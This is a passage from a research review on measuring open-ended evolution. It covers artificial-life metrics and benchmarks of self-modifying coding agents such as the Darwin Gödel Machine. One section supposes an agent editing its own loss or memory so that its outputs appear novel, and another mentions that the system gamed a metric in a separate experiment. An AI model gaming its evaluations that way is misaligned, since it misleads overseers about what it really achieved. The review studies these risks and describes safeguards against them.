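| High mutation rate | +0.80 | +0.3 | −2.6 | no rise |
| Small population | +0.33 | no rise | −0.23 | no rise |
| Fitness sharing | +0.63 | no rise | near maximum | +0.91 |

Fitness sharing raised change but not novelty, which suggests that the population was cycling through genomes it had already found. Fitness sharing was also the only setup that raised ecology, and the only one that rewards rarity. On the switching landscape, change spiked after each switch and then returned to the baseline.

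In most variants, complexity rose to the length of the genome and stopped there. On any fitness peak, altering a single bit lowers fitness, so every bit counts as meaningful. The metric can therefore show that a population has reached a peak, but not how good the peak is.

These results depend on details of the set-up. In an October 2018 preprint, Dolson and colleagues used much stronger selection, choosing each parent as the best of 15 candidates instead of the best of 2, and reset three random bits at every birth. In that set-up, fitness sharing raised final novelty and lowered complexity. Longer genomes, a higher K and both changes in population size also raised final novelty. The preprint attributes the extra novelty to the pressure to explore uncommon genotypes, and the later article attributes its absence to cycling. Both explanations are reasonable, but if either result would have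 fitted expectations, the agreement is weak evidence that the novelty metric works. The stagnating baseline is a better test because it had a clear prediction that could have failed.

### Tests in Avida

The second system, Avida, is a world of small computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, into the space of other programs. Dolson and colleagues compared an empty environment, where a program gains only by copying itself more efficiently, with Logic-9, where programs get extra processor time for computing logic functions. They ran each environment 30 times at population sizes of 500, 1,000 and 2,000.

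Complexity differed clearly between the two environments. In the empty environment it rose quickly, then fell and levelled off, probably because simpler programs copy themselves faster. In Logic-9 it kept rising because the programs that make the best use of the rewards are complex. Both patterns match earlier measurements in Avida.

The change and novelty curves were nearly identical, so the populations seldom went back to old genotypes. That fits earlier evidence that fitness in Avida keeps increasing, which would leave old genotypes unable to compete. Both curves declined slowly, presumably because improvements became harder to find. Ecology stayed low throughout, as expected in environments with only one niche.

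Dolson and colleagues also varied t in the empty environment. Theory predicts a change of at most about 1 per interval there, because either one better genotype takes over or the current one stays. When t equaled the population size, average change was consistent with 1. Smaller values of t gave much more variable results, and larger values reduced the noise only slightly.

Change was higher in Logic-9, but only because t was too short. With a long enough filter, change there would also be at most 1. Dolson and colleagues consider the extra sensitivity a benefit, since several lineages can keep pace with one another for longer in a richer environment. But it also makes systems harder to compare. Researchers have to measure t in generations and keep it proportional to population size, and even then fewer lineages pass the filter when selection is stronger.

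### Chromaria

*What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, by Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria, proposed measuring the obstacles that stop innovation. MODES grew out of this proposal. Lisa Soros used the preliminary version of MODES to test a theory about what open-ended evolution requires.

She worked with Chromaria, a simulated world that Soros and Stanley introduced in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2014). Its creatures are coloured shapes born at the centre of a plane. Each gets a single attempt to "plant" itself, and it may reproduce only if the colours at the chosen spot match its own. At first, only the world's colourful borders offer suitable places. A planted creature's body becomes part of the scenery, so later creatures can match its colours.

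Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions for open-ended evolution. Organisms must meet some nontrivial minimum standard before they reproduce, new organisms must create new ways of meeting it, organisms must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world, and their potential size and complexity must have no built-in limit. In their first experiment, the simulated world Chromaria stagnated when they removed one of the conditions.

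Soros (2018) ran a larger set of experiments for her dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*. According to Dolson and colleagues, she assessed change and novelty by the appearance of new species, which she defined by colour pattern. She assessed ecology using pictures of the world and the number of species, and complexity using the number of elements in the networks that control the creatures. She removed each of the first three conditions in separate controls and found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria need all three.

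Dolson and colleagues designed MODES for this kind of use, which shows what a particular modification does without first settling whether Chromaria is open-ended. However, the complexity measure is cruder than a knockout count, because a network can contain elements that contribute nothing. A condition that Chromaria needs also may not be necessary in other systems.

### What single knockouts miss

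Single knockouts miss backups like D and E in the six-site genome, as well as sites whose individual effects are too small to detect. Testing every combination of changes would find both, but *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) puts the number of variants of a genome with l sites at around Dˡ, where D is the number of options at each site. With only two options, 100 sites already give about 10³⁰ variants.

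Moreno (2024), in *Methods to Estimate Cryptic Sequence Complexity*, therefore proposes to estimate the number of hidden sites by sampling, in three ways.

- For small effects, disable random groups of sites and record how the chance of a detectable loss grows with the size of the group. In a test genome with 50 such sites, the estimate was 30, and the average effect came out too large.
- For backups, keep disabling sites until no more can go without a detectable loss. The six-site genome would shrink to A, F and either D or E. Repeating this in different orders shows which sites are often absent but essential when present. The method found 80 of 94 redundant sites in a test genome.
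- For all useful sites together, treat each stripped-down genome as a trap and each site as an animal, and apply the statistics that biologists use to estimate wild populations from repeated captures. Five stripped-down genomes gave an estimate of 558 sites, and the true number was 555.

The last result is impressive, but Moreno had set the effect of every site in advance, and the tests did not deal with random variation in measured fitness, which real simulations have plenty of.

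### When fitness is not a number

A knockout test needs a way to tell whether fitness has fallen. An NK landscape assigns each genome a fitness value, but in many artificial worlds organisms just compete to reproduce. Dolson and colleagues suggest using the average number of offspring over a lifetime in those worlds.

Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, instead staged direct competitions in DISHTINY, a simulation of digital cells that can form multicellular bodies. They followed one population through 101 three-hour stages and took the most common genome from each. After screening out instructions that had no visible effect on behaviour, they disabled the others one at a time and ran each altered strain against the original, starting from equal numbers. An instruction counted if disabling it made the strain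 do worse than expected from contests between identical copies.

Competition showed that 21 knockouts that had looked neutral in the screening were harmful. The count of important instructions peaked at 48 and then declined, but part of the decline may come from the test. Later genomes ran more slowly, so contests of fixed length covered fewer steps and were less likely to detect small differences.

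Fitness also depended on which other organisms were present. In four of the 100 stages, the population lost to its predecessor when the two competed alone but won when a second strain that had evolved alongside them was present. So an instruction could be meaningful in one community and useless in another.

The same study gives good evidence for measuring the hallmarks separately, because a single score for open-endedness would have hidden how differently they changed. One new body form appeared as the number of important instructions dropped from more than 30 to fewer than 10, and a later specimen of that form beat the preceding population in every setting. At another point, the number of important instructions jumped from 11 to 27 while the body form stayed the same. Two measures of complexity moved in opposite directions when a bar-shaped body first appeared. The new body used 17 kinds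 of interaction with its surroundings, compared with 6 in the previous stage, but had 12 fewer important instructions.

### Use beyond Avida

In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) object that MODES applies only to specific systems and that some of its metrics make sense only in Avida. The second objection is too strong, since Dolson and colleagues ran all four metrics on NK landscapes. But the full procedure does need a record of descent, a genome made of separate parts and a usable measure of fitness. Change, novelty and ecology can be measured without knockouts if researchers have another way to define components, as Soros did by using species. Complexity is harder to transfer to other systems. Dolson and colleagues argue that their metrics could apply to a long-running experiment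 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, but concede that complexity is harder to quantify there than in a simulation.

López-Díaz and colleagues propose a more portable measure, Ω, which needs only the sequence of states that a system passes through. Ω is high when the system repeatedly enters different long-lasting cycles. It is zero if the system settles into one cycle or keeps producing new states without ever returning to any. They present Ω as a sign of recurring novelty, which is one aspect of open-endedness. Ω cannot show whether any state is useful, because the sequence alone doesn't contain that information.

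## Novelty judged by an observer, and doubts about any fixed test

MODES counts a component as new if it passes the filters and has never appeared in the record, whether or not anyone would find it surprising. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) instead defines novelty by what a particular observer can predict. Under its definition, an open-ended system keeps producing things that the observer could not have predicted but can learn to understand.

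### Novelty and learnability

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as papers, programs or game strategies. An observer studies the first t artifacts and then predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
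- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, wherever the observer stops studying, something harder to predict always lies further ahead, and studying more always improves the predictions.

White noise on a television fails the novelty condition because later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A repeating pattern also fails, because an observer who has worked out the cycle can predict everything that follows. The learnability condition excludes a television that keeps switching to a new, randomly chosen kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but seeing earlier kinds of noise doesn't help them predict the next.

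A growing body of mathematics can meet both conditions. A reader who knows only arithmetic would find calculus hard to predict and topology harder still, but learning calculus would help them predict the theory of differential equations. The simplest loss with both properties is T − t, where t is the number of papers read so far and T is the position of the paper being predicted. Someone who has read 10 papers has a loss of 10 on paper 20 and 20 on paper 30. After they read five more, their loss on paper 20 falls to 5.

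Real mathematics would probably fail the strict definition, since a paper on knots may not help anyone predict a paper on prime numbers. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the learnability requirement is strict, and suggest a weaker version in which a longer history has to help with high probability, but not always.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. Someone who already knew perfect play in Go would find nothing new in the strategies of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. An average player would eventually stop learning from them because they become too strange to imitate. AdA, an agent trained on billions of possible tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended with a time horizon of one month.

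Once the observer is fixed, researchers can test the claim, for instance by measuring how well people predict the system's next artifacts. Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to choose the loss without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and invent others that happened to be novel and learnable. The loss also determines what counts as interesting, so the definition still depends on the judgement of whoever chooses the loss. For a research student reading papers, for example, a suitable loss would depend on a paper's method but not its font.

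### Counting solved challenges

Some systems generate their own challenges, and researchers can count how many of these the system goes on to solve. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains a walker on each course. It makes new courses by mutating old ones, and replaces a course's walker if one from another course does better there. For such systems, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds 1 to the count if

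1. it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers that the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and
2. the system eventually solves it.

Including archived walkers prevents an old challenge from counting again just because the current walkers have lost the skill.

The original POET describes each course by a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width. Its count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because it was running out of new combinations. The enhanced version draws the ground with small neural networks that can grow more complex. Its count rose almost linearly for 60,000 iterations, with a slight slowdown after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to train on. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because there is a limit to what a walker can physically cross.

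How strict ANNECS is depends on the generator and the filter. Suppose the filter rejects a course as too easy only if an existing walker completes more than 99% of it. The generator could add a small stump near the end of an old course, so that the best walker falls after 98%. After brief training the walker would get past the stump, and the generator could add another. Every variant would add 1 to the count, although the walkers would learn almost nothing. Neither condition tests whether a course poses a new kind of problem. POET tests this separately by favouring courses on which the walkers rank in an unusual order, but another system could report ANNECS without such a step. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) treats a rising count as a sign of novel and interesting environments, which is justified only when the generator and the filter are strict.

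Wang and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the count. They took 15 courses from early, middle and late stages of five runs and trained new walkers on them, either directly or through a series of gradually steeper versions. The new walkers got as much computation as POET had used. They could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones, so the courses had become harder.

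### Recurrence times

Other measures need neither an observer nor a set of challenges, only the sequence of states that a system passes through. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, start from the fact that a closed deterministic system with a finite number of states must eventually repeat itself. A row of w cells, each on or off, has 2ʷ configurations, so under a fixed rule it must start repeating within 2ʷ steps. This limit is the Poincaré recurrence time. Adams and colleagues divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that can change the organism's rule, and call the organism open-ended if it shows both of the following:

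- Unbounded evolution: its sequence of states, or of rules, runs for longer than the recurrence time of an isolated organism without repeating.
- Innovation: no isolated organism with a fixed rule could produce its sequence of states.

The innovation requirement excludes a strip taken from a larger row of cells that follows one fixed rule. Such a strip may go without repeating, but only because new patterns keep entering at its edges.

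Adams and colleagues tested changing the rule based on the organism and the environment together, based on the environment alone, and at random. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended. In the first column of results, organism and environment have the same width.

| Organism width | Organism and environment | Environment alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
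| 5 | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

They conclude that only rules that depend on the organism's own state continue to produce open-endedness as systems grow. The evidence comes only from very small systems, and the trend is less favourable when the environment is larger. With an environment 2.5 times as wide as the organism, the share fell from 28% at width 3 to 5% at width 7.

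Innovation was a weak requirement. More than 99% of the runs in the other two variants satisfied it, because almost any change of rule produces a sequence that no fixed rule could. Every organism with randomly changing rules ended up alternating between all cells on and all cells off. Some still counted as open-ended because they took longer than 2ʷ steps to reach that cycle.

### The Omega measure

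Ω, the measure proposed by López-Díaz and colleagues, rewards systems for entering cycles and staying in them. If a system runs for T steps,

Ω(T) = (1/T²) × Σ dⱼkⱼ,

where kⱼ is the length of the j-th cycle and dⱼ is the time the system spends revisiting known states before it reaches a new one.

López-Díaz and colleagues applied Ω to random Boolean networks, in which each of 100 nodes is on or off according to a random logical function of other nodes. They ran 1,000 networks for a million steps at each level of connectivity. Ordinary deterministic networks scored close to zero. When all nodes updated together and connections were sparse, networks that occasionally switched to another set of functions scored highest. In densely connected networks, the highest scores came from "modal" rules, which make some outputs depend on whether any or all of a group of nodes are on. When the wiring was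 uneven and the update order random, occasional switching scored near zero, while modal rules still did best at high connectivity. Networks whose rules constantly mutated at random scored poorly. The highest-scoring mechanism therefore depends on the network's wiring and update order.

The formula can score a system that repeats one long cycle above a system that keeps finding new, shorter ones. Suppose system A passes through 500 new states in 1,000 steps and then repeats them once. Its score is 500 × 500 / 1,000² = 0.25. System B finds ten different cycles, each with 50 new states that it repeats once, and scores 10 × 50 × 50 / 1,000² = 0.025, a tenth of A's score. Watching for longer doesn't help, because if A stays in its loop and B keeps finding new cycles of the same length, both scores shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T. López-Díaz and colleagues saw a similar effect in simple cellular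 automata, where some rules scored highly because they return exactly to earlier states after a long period.

In any system with a fixed, finite set of states, Ω approaches zero as T grows. López-Díaz and colleagues therefore present it as a diagnostic for a limited period of observation, and scores are comparable only across periods of equal length.

### Three kinds of open-endedness

To compute Ω, researchers must first list the variables that describe the system, and some important innovations change that list. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) classifies novelties by how much of the description must change. A model describes the system's current behaviour, and a meta-model contains the concepts used to build such models.

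| Kind of novelty | What must change | Possible example in simulated creatures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | nothing | limbs of a new length |
| Expansive | the model | legs, where creatures only slithered before |
| Transformational | the meta-model | flight, where creatures only moved on land |

Each kind of open-endedness is the continued production of useful novelties of that kind. Taylor judges all novelties against the description that applied when the system started. If he used the current description instead, only the first instance of a transformational novelty would count as transformational, because the description would include the new concept from then on.

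Exploratory open-endedness can last a very long time, because there may be too many combinations to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe.

### Trivial systems that pass

A measure can also give a high score to a system that nobody would consider open-ended. According to Channon, Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution in 2000 as unbounded growth in a complexity measure called "cpx", and then showed that a trivial system satisfies the definition.

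Hintze made a broader argument of this kind in 2019. Taylor describes Hintze's model in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. Agents start at the centre of a grid and follow a path written in their genomes as a string of "left", "right" and "forward". They earn points for each square they cross, and more points for squares that few others cross. Hintze measured complexity by the compressed size of the genome, and diversity by the number of edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another, and found that both kept growing. He claimed that the model met all the requirements for open-ended evolution proposed in several earlier papers, although its behaviour was underwhelming, and concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity.

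Taylor disputes that the model meets all the requirements, and says that Hintze misread some of Taylor's. He also argues that the model shows only exploratory open-endedness, because each gene has one fixed meaning and no genome can produce a new kind of action. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, call the model's diversity trivial because the agents are statistically very similar. They respond by requiring that new entities be "interesting", but admit that the word is vague and subjective. Hintze's criticism of the measures still holds despite these replies. Long random strings also compress badly and differ from one another in many places, so both of his measures would rise if genomes grew longer at random.

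Hughes and colleagues' definition has the same problem. In a random walk, a point moves one step left or right at random on an endless line. The best prediction is that it will be where the observer last saw it, and the expected squared error is the number of steps since then, or T − t. This is the same loss as in the mathematics example, so a random walk is both novel and learnable for an observer who uses squared error. One could exclude it on the grounds that position on a line is not worth predicting, but the definition does not supply that judgement. Aimless drift in self-modifying agents can resemble a random walk, so it can look open-ended to an observer who only measures how far each version has moved from earlier ones.

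Wang and colleagues anticipate a similar complaint about POET, that it might be exploring possible courses almost at random. They answer that the walkers can cross very rough ground and brace for a landing after a long fall. This is a good answer, but they could give it only by watching the walkers, not by using ANNECS.

### Systems that outgrow the detector

A stricter test would exclude more trivial systems but could still miss real innovations. Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that an open-ended system may outgrow any fixed detector. The "emergence" problem of activity statistics is one example, because a detector built from existing concepts cannot register a novelty that requires a new concept. The study behind this argument, summarised in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), used Stringmol, an artificial chemistry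 in which an arms race with parasites led to a series of innovations. Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures of evolutionary activity, then added measures designed for particular innovations, and they expect any study of open-endedness to need both steps.

Letting the detector learn can reduce the problem. Packard and colleagues describe a study of patents in which an algorithm identified clusters of related inventions as the data arrived, so nobody had to list the clusters in advance. The algorithm could still find only patterns visible in its input. Like any evaluator that changes between rounds, it also makes early and late results harder to compare.

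### Comparisons without a final test

In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) report that the field has no agreed gold-standard measure, and that the steps on a graded scale from definitely not open-ended to very strongly open-ended remain unclear. But researchers can compare versions of one system without a universal scale, as they did in the Chromaria experiments and as Wang and colleagues did with POET.

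Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, studied Flow-Lenia, a simulated world of moving matter that carries its own rules of behaviour. They compared several methods for deciding which rules survive when two streams of matter meet, and chose the one with the highest evolutionary activity. They then mapped possible worlds by evolutionary activity, compressibility and the distribution of matter. A search that generated its own varied targets on this map covered significantly more of it than random sampling did.

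Biases in the measure also bias such comparisons. Michel and colleagues calculate activity by summing the squares of all increases in each component's share of the matter. A component that jumps from 10% to 30% between two samples adds 0.04, but if an extra sample catches it at 20%, the same rise adds only 0.02. Runs are therefore comparable only if they use the same sampling interval. Michel and colleagues also chose their method for its high activity, so that activity is not independent evidence that the method produces richer evolution.

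### When the agent is the observer

Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be its own observer. If the system uses its observations to improve itself, they call it a proxy observer, because the observer is no longer outside the system. AlphaGo, a Go program, did this when it played against itself. Its search found moves that its current strategy did not predict, and training then changed the strategy to include them. An agent and a human observer can also reach different verdicts without either being wrong. If the agent has a better memory, its products may remain learnable for it long after people can no longer follow them.

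A self-modifying agent may also be able to edit the observer. The definition requires a loss chosen without knowledge of the system, and an agent that can rewrite its own loss may violate this. It could change which features count until its latest outputs appear novel and learnable. It could also delete part of its memory, so that old results become surprising again. An outside observer with the full history would recognise them, but the agent's own measurements would not reveal the repetition.

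Developers can avoid this by keeping the observer out of the agent's reach. For example, they could train a prediction model on the outputs of the agent's first 10 versions, save a copy, then train it on the next 10 and save another. They would then score both copies' predictions of the outputs of versions 21 to 40, using a loss function they fixed at the start. The outputs would count as novel if each copy's errors grow on later versions, and as learnable if the 20-version copy makes smaller errors than the 10-version copy. An agent that drifts randomly could still pass, so the developers would also need to test whether the later outputs are any better.

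## What benchmarks show about agents that rewrite their own code

Researchers usually test whether later versions of a self-modifying agent are better by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Most choose coding tasks, because an agent that gets better at writing code may also get better at rewriting itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fairly complete set of controls for finding out why its score rose.

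### The archive loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model, a tool for running shell commands and a tool that can only view or overwrite whole files. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds. Each round goes like this:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Diagnose. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
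3. Rewrite. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. Store. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total weight. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. For example, an agent that scores 50% and has nine children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One that scores 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The search can therefore go back to weak versions. The lineage of the best agent in the SWE-bench run includes two versions that scored lower than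 their parents.

In SWE-bench, an agent repairs a described problem in a Python project, and hidden tests check the repair. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, its score rose 24.0 points on the 50 tasks used in the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, where most of the tasks were new, it rose 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench score is probably somewhat too high as well, because it comes from tasks that also guided the search.

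The agents gave themselves tools for viewing a file by line and replacing part of it. They also began making several attempts at a task and having another model pick the best one.

### What each control rules out

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three variants, each of which started from the same agent.

| Run | Who writes the changes | Which version becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
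|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | the parent | any, by the weights above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | the initial agent | any, by the weights above | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | the parent | the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | the parent | the latest working one | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the run without an archive, edits accumulated without any selection by score. Performance rose by only 3 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot, so accumulated editing alone can't explain the full system's gains. This run lacked both stored versions and selection, so it can't show what the archive itself contributes. The greedy run is a better test of that because it kept every version but always built on the best one. It ended 10.3 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8.0 points below on Polyglot, which suggests that going back to weaker versions helps.

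The fixed-improver run tests whether the agent gets better at rewriting itself. It had as many rounds as the full system and was also scored by its best result, so luck should have helped both about equally. Its scores rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, so more than half of the full system's gain is possible without a better improver. The full system gained another 11 and 10 points, which are the evidence that self-modification helped.

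In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children (about 41) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (about 26) in the fixed-improver run. Choosing the best of 41 usable versions instead of 26 would raise the top score by only about a point through luck.

The comparison with the controls has two weaknesses. First, the differences amount to few tasks, since 10 points on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50. The full system's score is stable, averaging 40.7% over three Polyglot runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeats of the controls. Second, the full system's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the fixed-improver and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stagnates, and the fixed improver's gains did taper off early. That is a good reason to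 prefer the full system, but it doesn't show how much of the difference the controls would have closed with another $12,000 each.

### Transfer to other benchmarks and models

Metric gaming is another possible explanation. The diagnosing model had access to the hidden tests for the failed tasks, so it could have proposed changes that hard-coded the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the changes and found no sign of this, although the system did game a different metric in a separate experiment. Transfer tests give stronger evidence against gaming, because answers memorised from one benchmark would not help on another.

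| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | as in the Polyglot run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | as in the SWE-bench run | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
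| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which had scored 30.7%. This is good evidence against benchmark gaming. The SWE-bench agent also kept its advantage with two models that weren't used in its evolution, so its changes don't just suit one model.

The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred poorly to other models. It gained 16.5 points with o3-mini, the model used to test it during the search, but only 1.3 and 1.2 points with the two Claude models, or about three tasks out of 225 each. Most of the changes probably made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have, although Zhang and colleagues describe the results as generalisation across models.

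### A version's own score and its descendants' scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine prefers parents with high scores, on the assumption that they will have better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found that it holds only weakly. They borrow the biological term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of agent a is the average score that the best member of its clade will have when the search ends:

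CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], where the maximum is over all a′ in the clade of a.

U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves, and the average E covers the randomness in the rest of the search. Nobody can know this value while the search is still running, so the system estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade).

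Suppose agent R has two children, A and B. A has two children, A1 and A2. B has one child, B1, which has a child, B2. Each agent has attempted ten tasks.

| Agent | Parent | Own passes | Clade passes | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | none | 4 of 10 | 36 of 70 | 51% |
| A | R | 6 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| A1 | A | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| A2 | A | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| B | R | 3 of 10 | 17 of 30 | 57% |
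| B1 | B | 6 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| B2 | B1 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

A's own score is twice B's. But both of A's children did worse than A, while B's line improved at every step, so B has the higher estimated CMP.

The estimate is an average, whereas CMP depends on the best member of the clade. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this mismatch by giving more tests to agents that do well. If B2 attempted 40 more tasks and passed 32, B's estimate would rise to 49 of 70, or 70%, although B had not changed.

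At each step, the system either tests an agent on one more task or creates a new agent. It creates one only if the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents. To choose a parent, the system draws a random plausible pass rate for each clade, based on the clade's passes and failures, and picks the clade with the highest draw. The draws vary more for clades with few results, so a clade that looks unpromising is still sometimes chosen.

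Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew CMP exactly could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources, and every rewrite uses the same amount. The result is a reason to aim for high CMP, but it doesn't cover a system that has only a rough estimate of it.

To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues waited until the runs had finished and found the best pass rate among each agent's descendants. They then measured how well that rate correlated with the number each method uses to choose parents. The comparison included the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies its best version so far. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

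| Method | Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's own score accounts for only about 8 to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. The clade estimate predicted better in every column, though only slightly in the unweighted SWE-bench column. It did so even though Wang and colleagues removed the branch with the best descendant before each prediction to keep the answer from leaking into the estimate. Each method also grew its own tree, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the predictor.

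The Huxley-Gödel Machine produced modestly more accurate agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. All three methods started from the same agent, used the same models and had a limit of 800 test attempts. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the initial agent scored 40.0%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%, though SICA ran into repeated errors partway through. On Polyglot, the initial score was 20.3% and the final scores, in the same order, were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark.

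The savings in computing time were much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench, against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, against 2,385. Some of the savings come from better engineering, because the system runs tests and rewrites in parallel without waiting for each batch to finish.

Wang and colleagues also ran a larger search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from another version that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same model.

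### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the step that reads the logs and proposes an improvement, and the prompt for that step is written for coding. This works as long as the task is also coding. But an agent that gets better at judging research papers won't necessarily get better at rewriting itself.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that does the task and the part that makes changes, the improver, into one program, and the agent may edit all of it. The improver starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. It can rewrite its own prompts, tools, memory and procedure.

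The system was tested on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing reward functions, which score a simulated robot's performance. Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks.

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
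| Fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The difference between the editable improver and the hand-customised system is not statistically significant. Letting the system edit its own improver therefore removed the need for human customisation, but did not clearly improve on it. The rise from zero on paper decisions also overstates the improvement. The initial agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, and an agent that learned only the format could get many accept-or-reject decisions right by guessing.

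These scores mix improvement at the task with improvement at improving. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called imp@k. They freeze an improver, let it create up to k new task agents from a given starting agent, and pick the best on validation tasks. Then

imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of the starting agent.

One experiment took improvers that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and gave each one 50 attempts in a new domain, that of grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. The improvers were chosen by how much each agent's descendants had gained, with less credit for gains that came many generations later. This criterion is similar to clade metaproductivity.

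| What came from the earlier run | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
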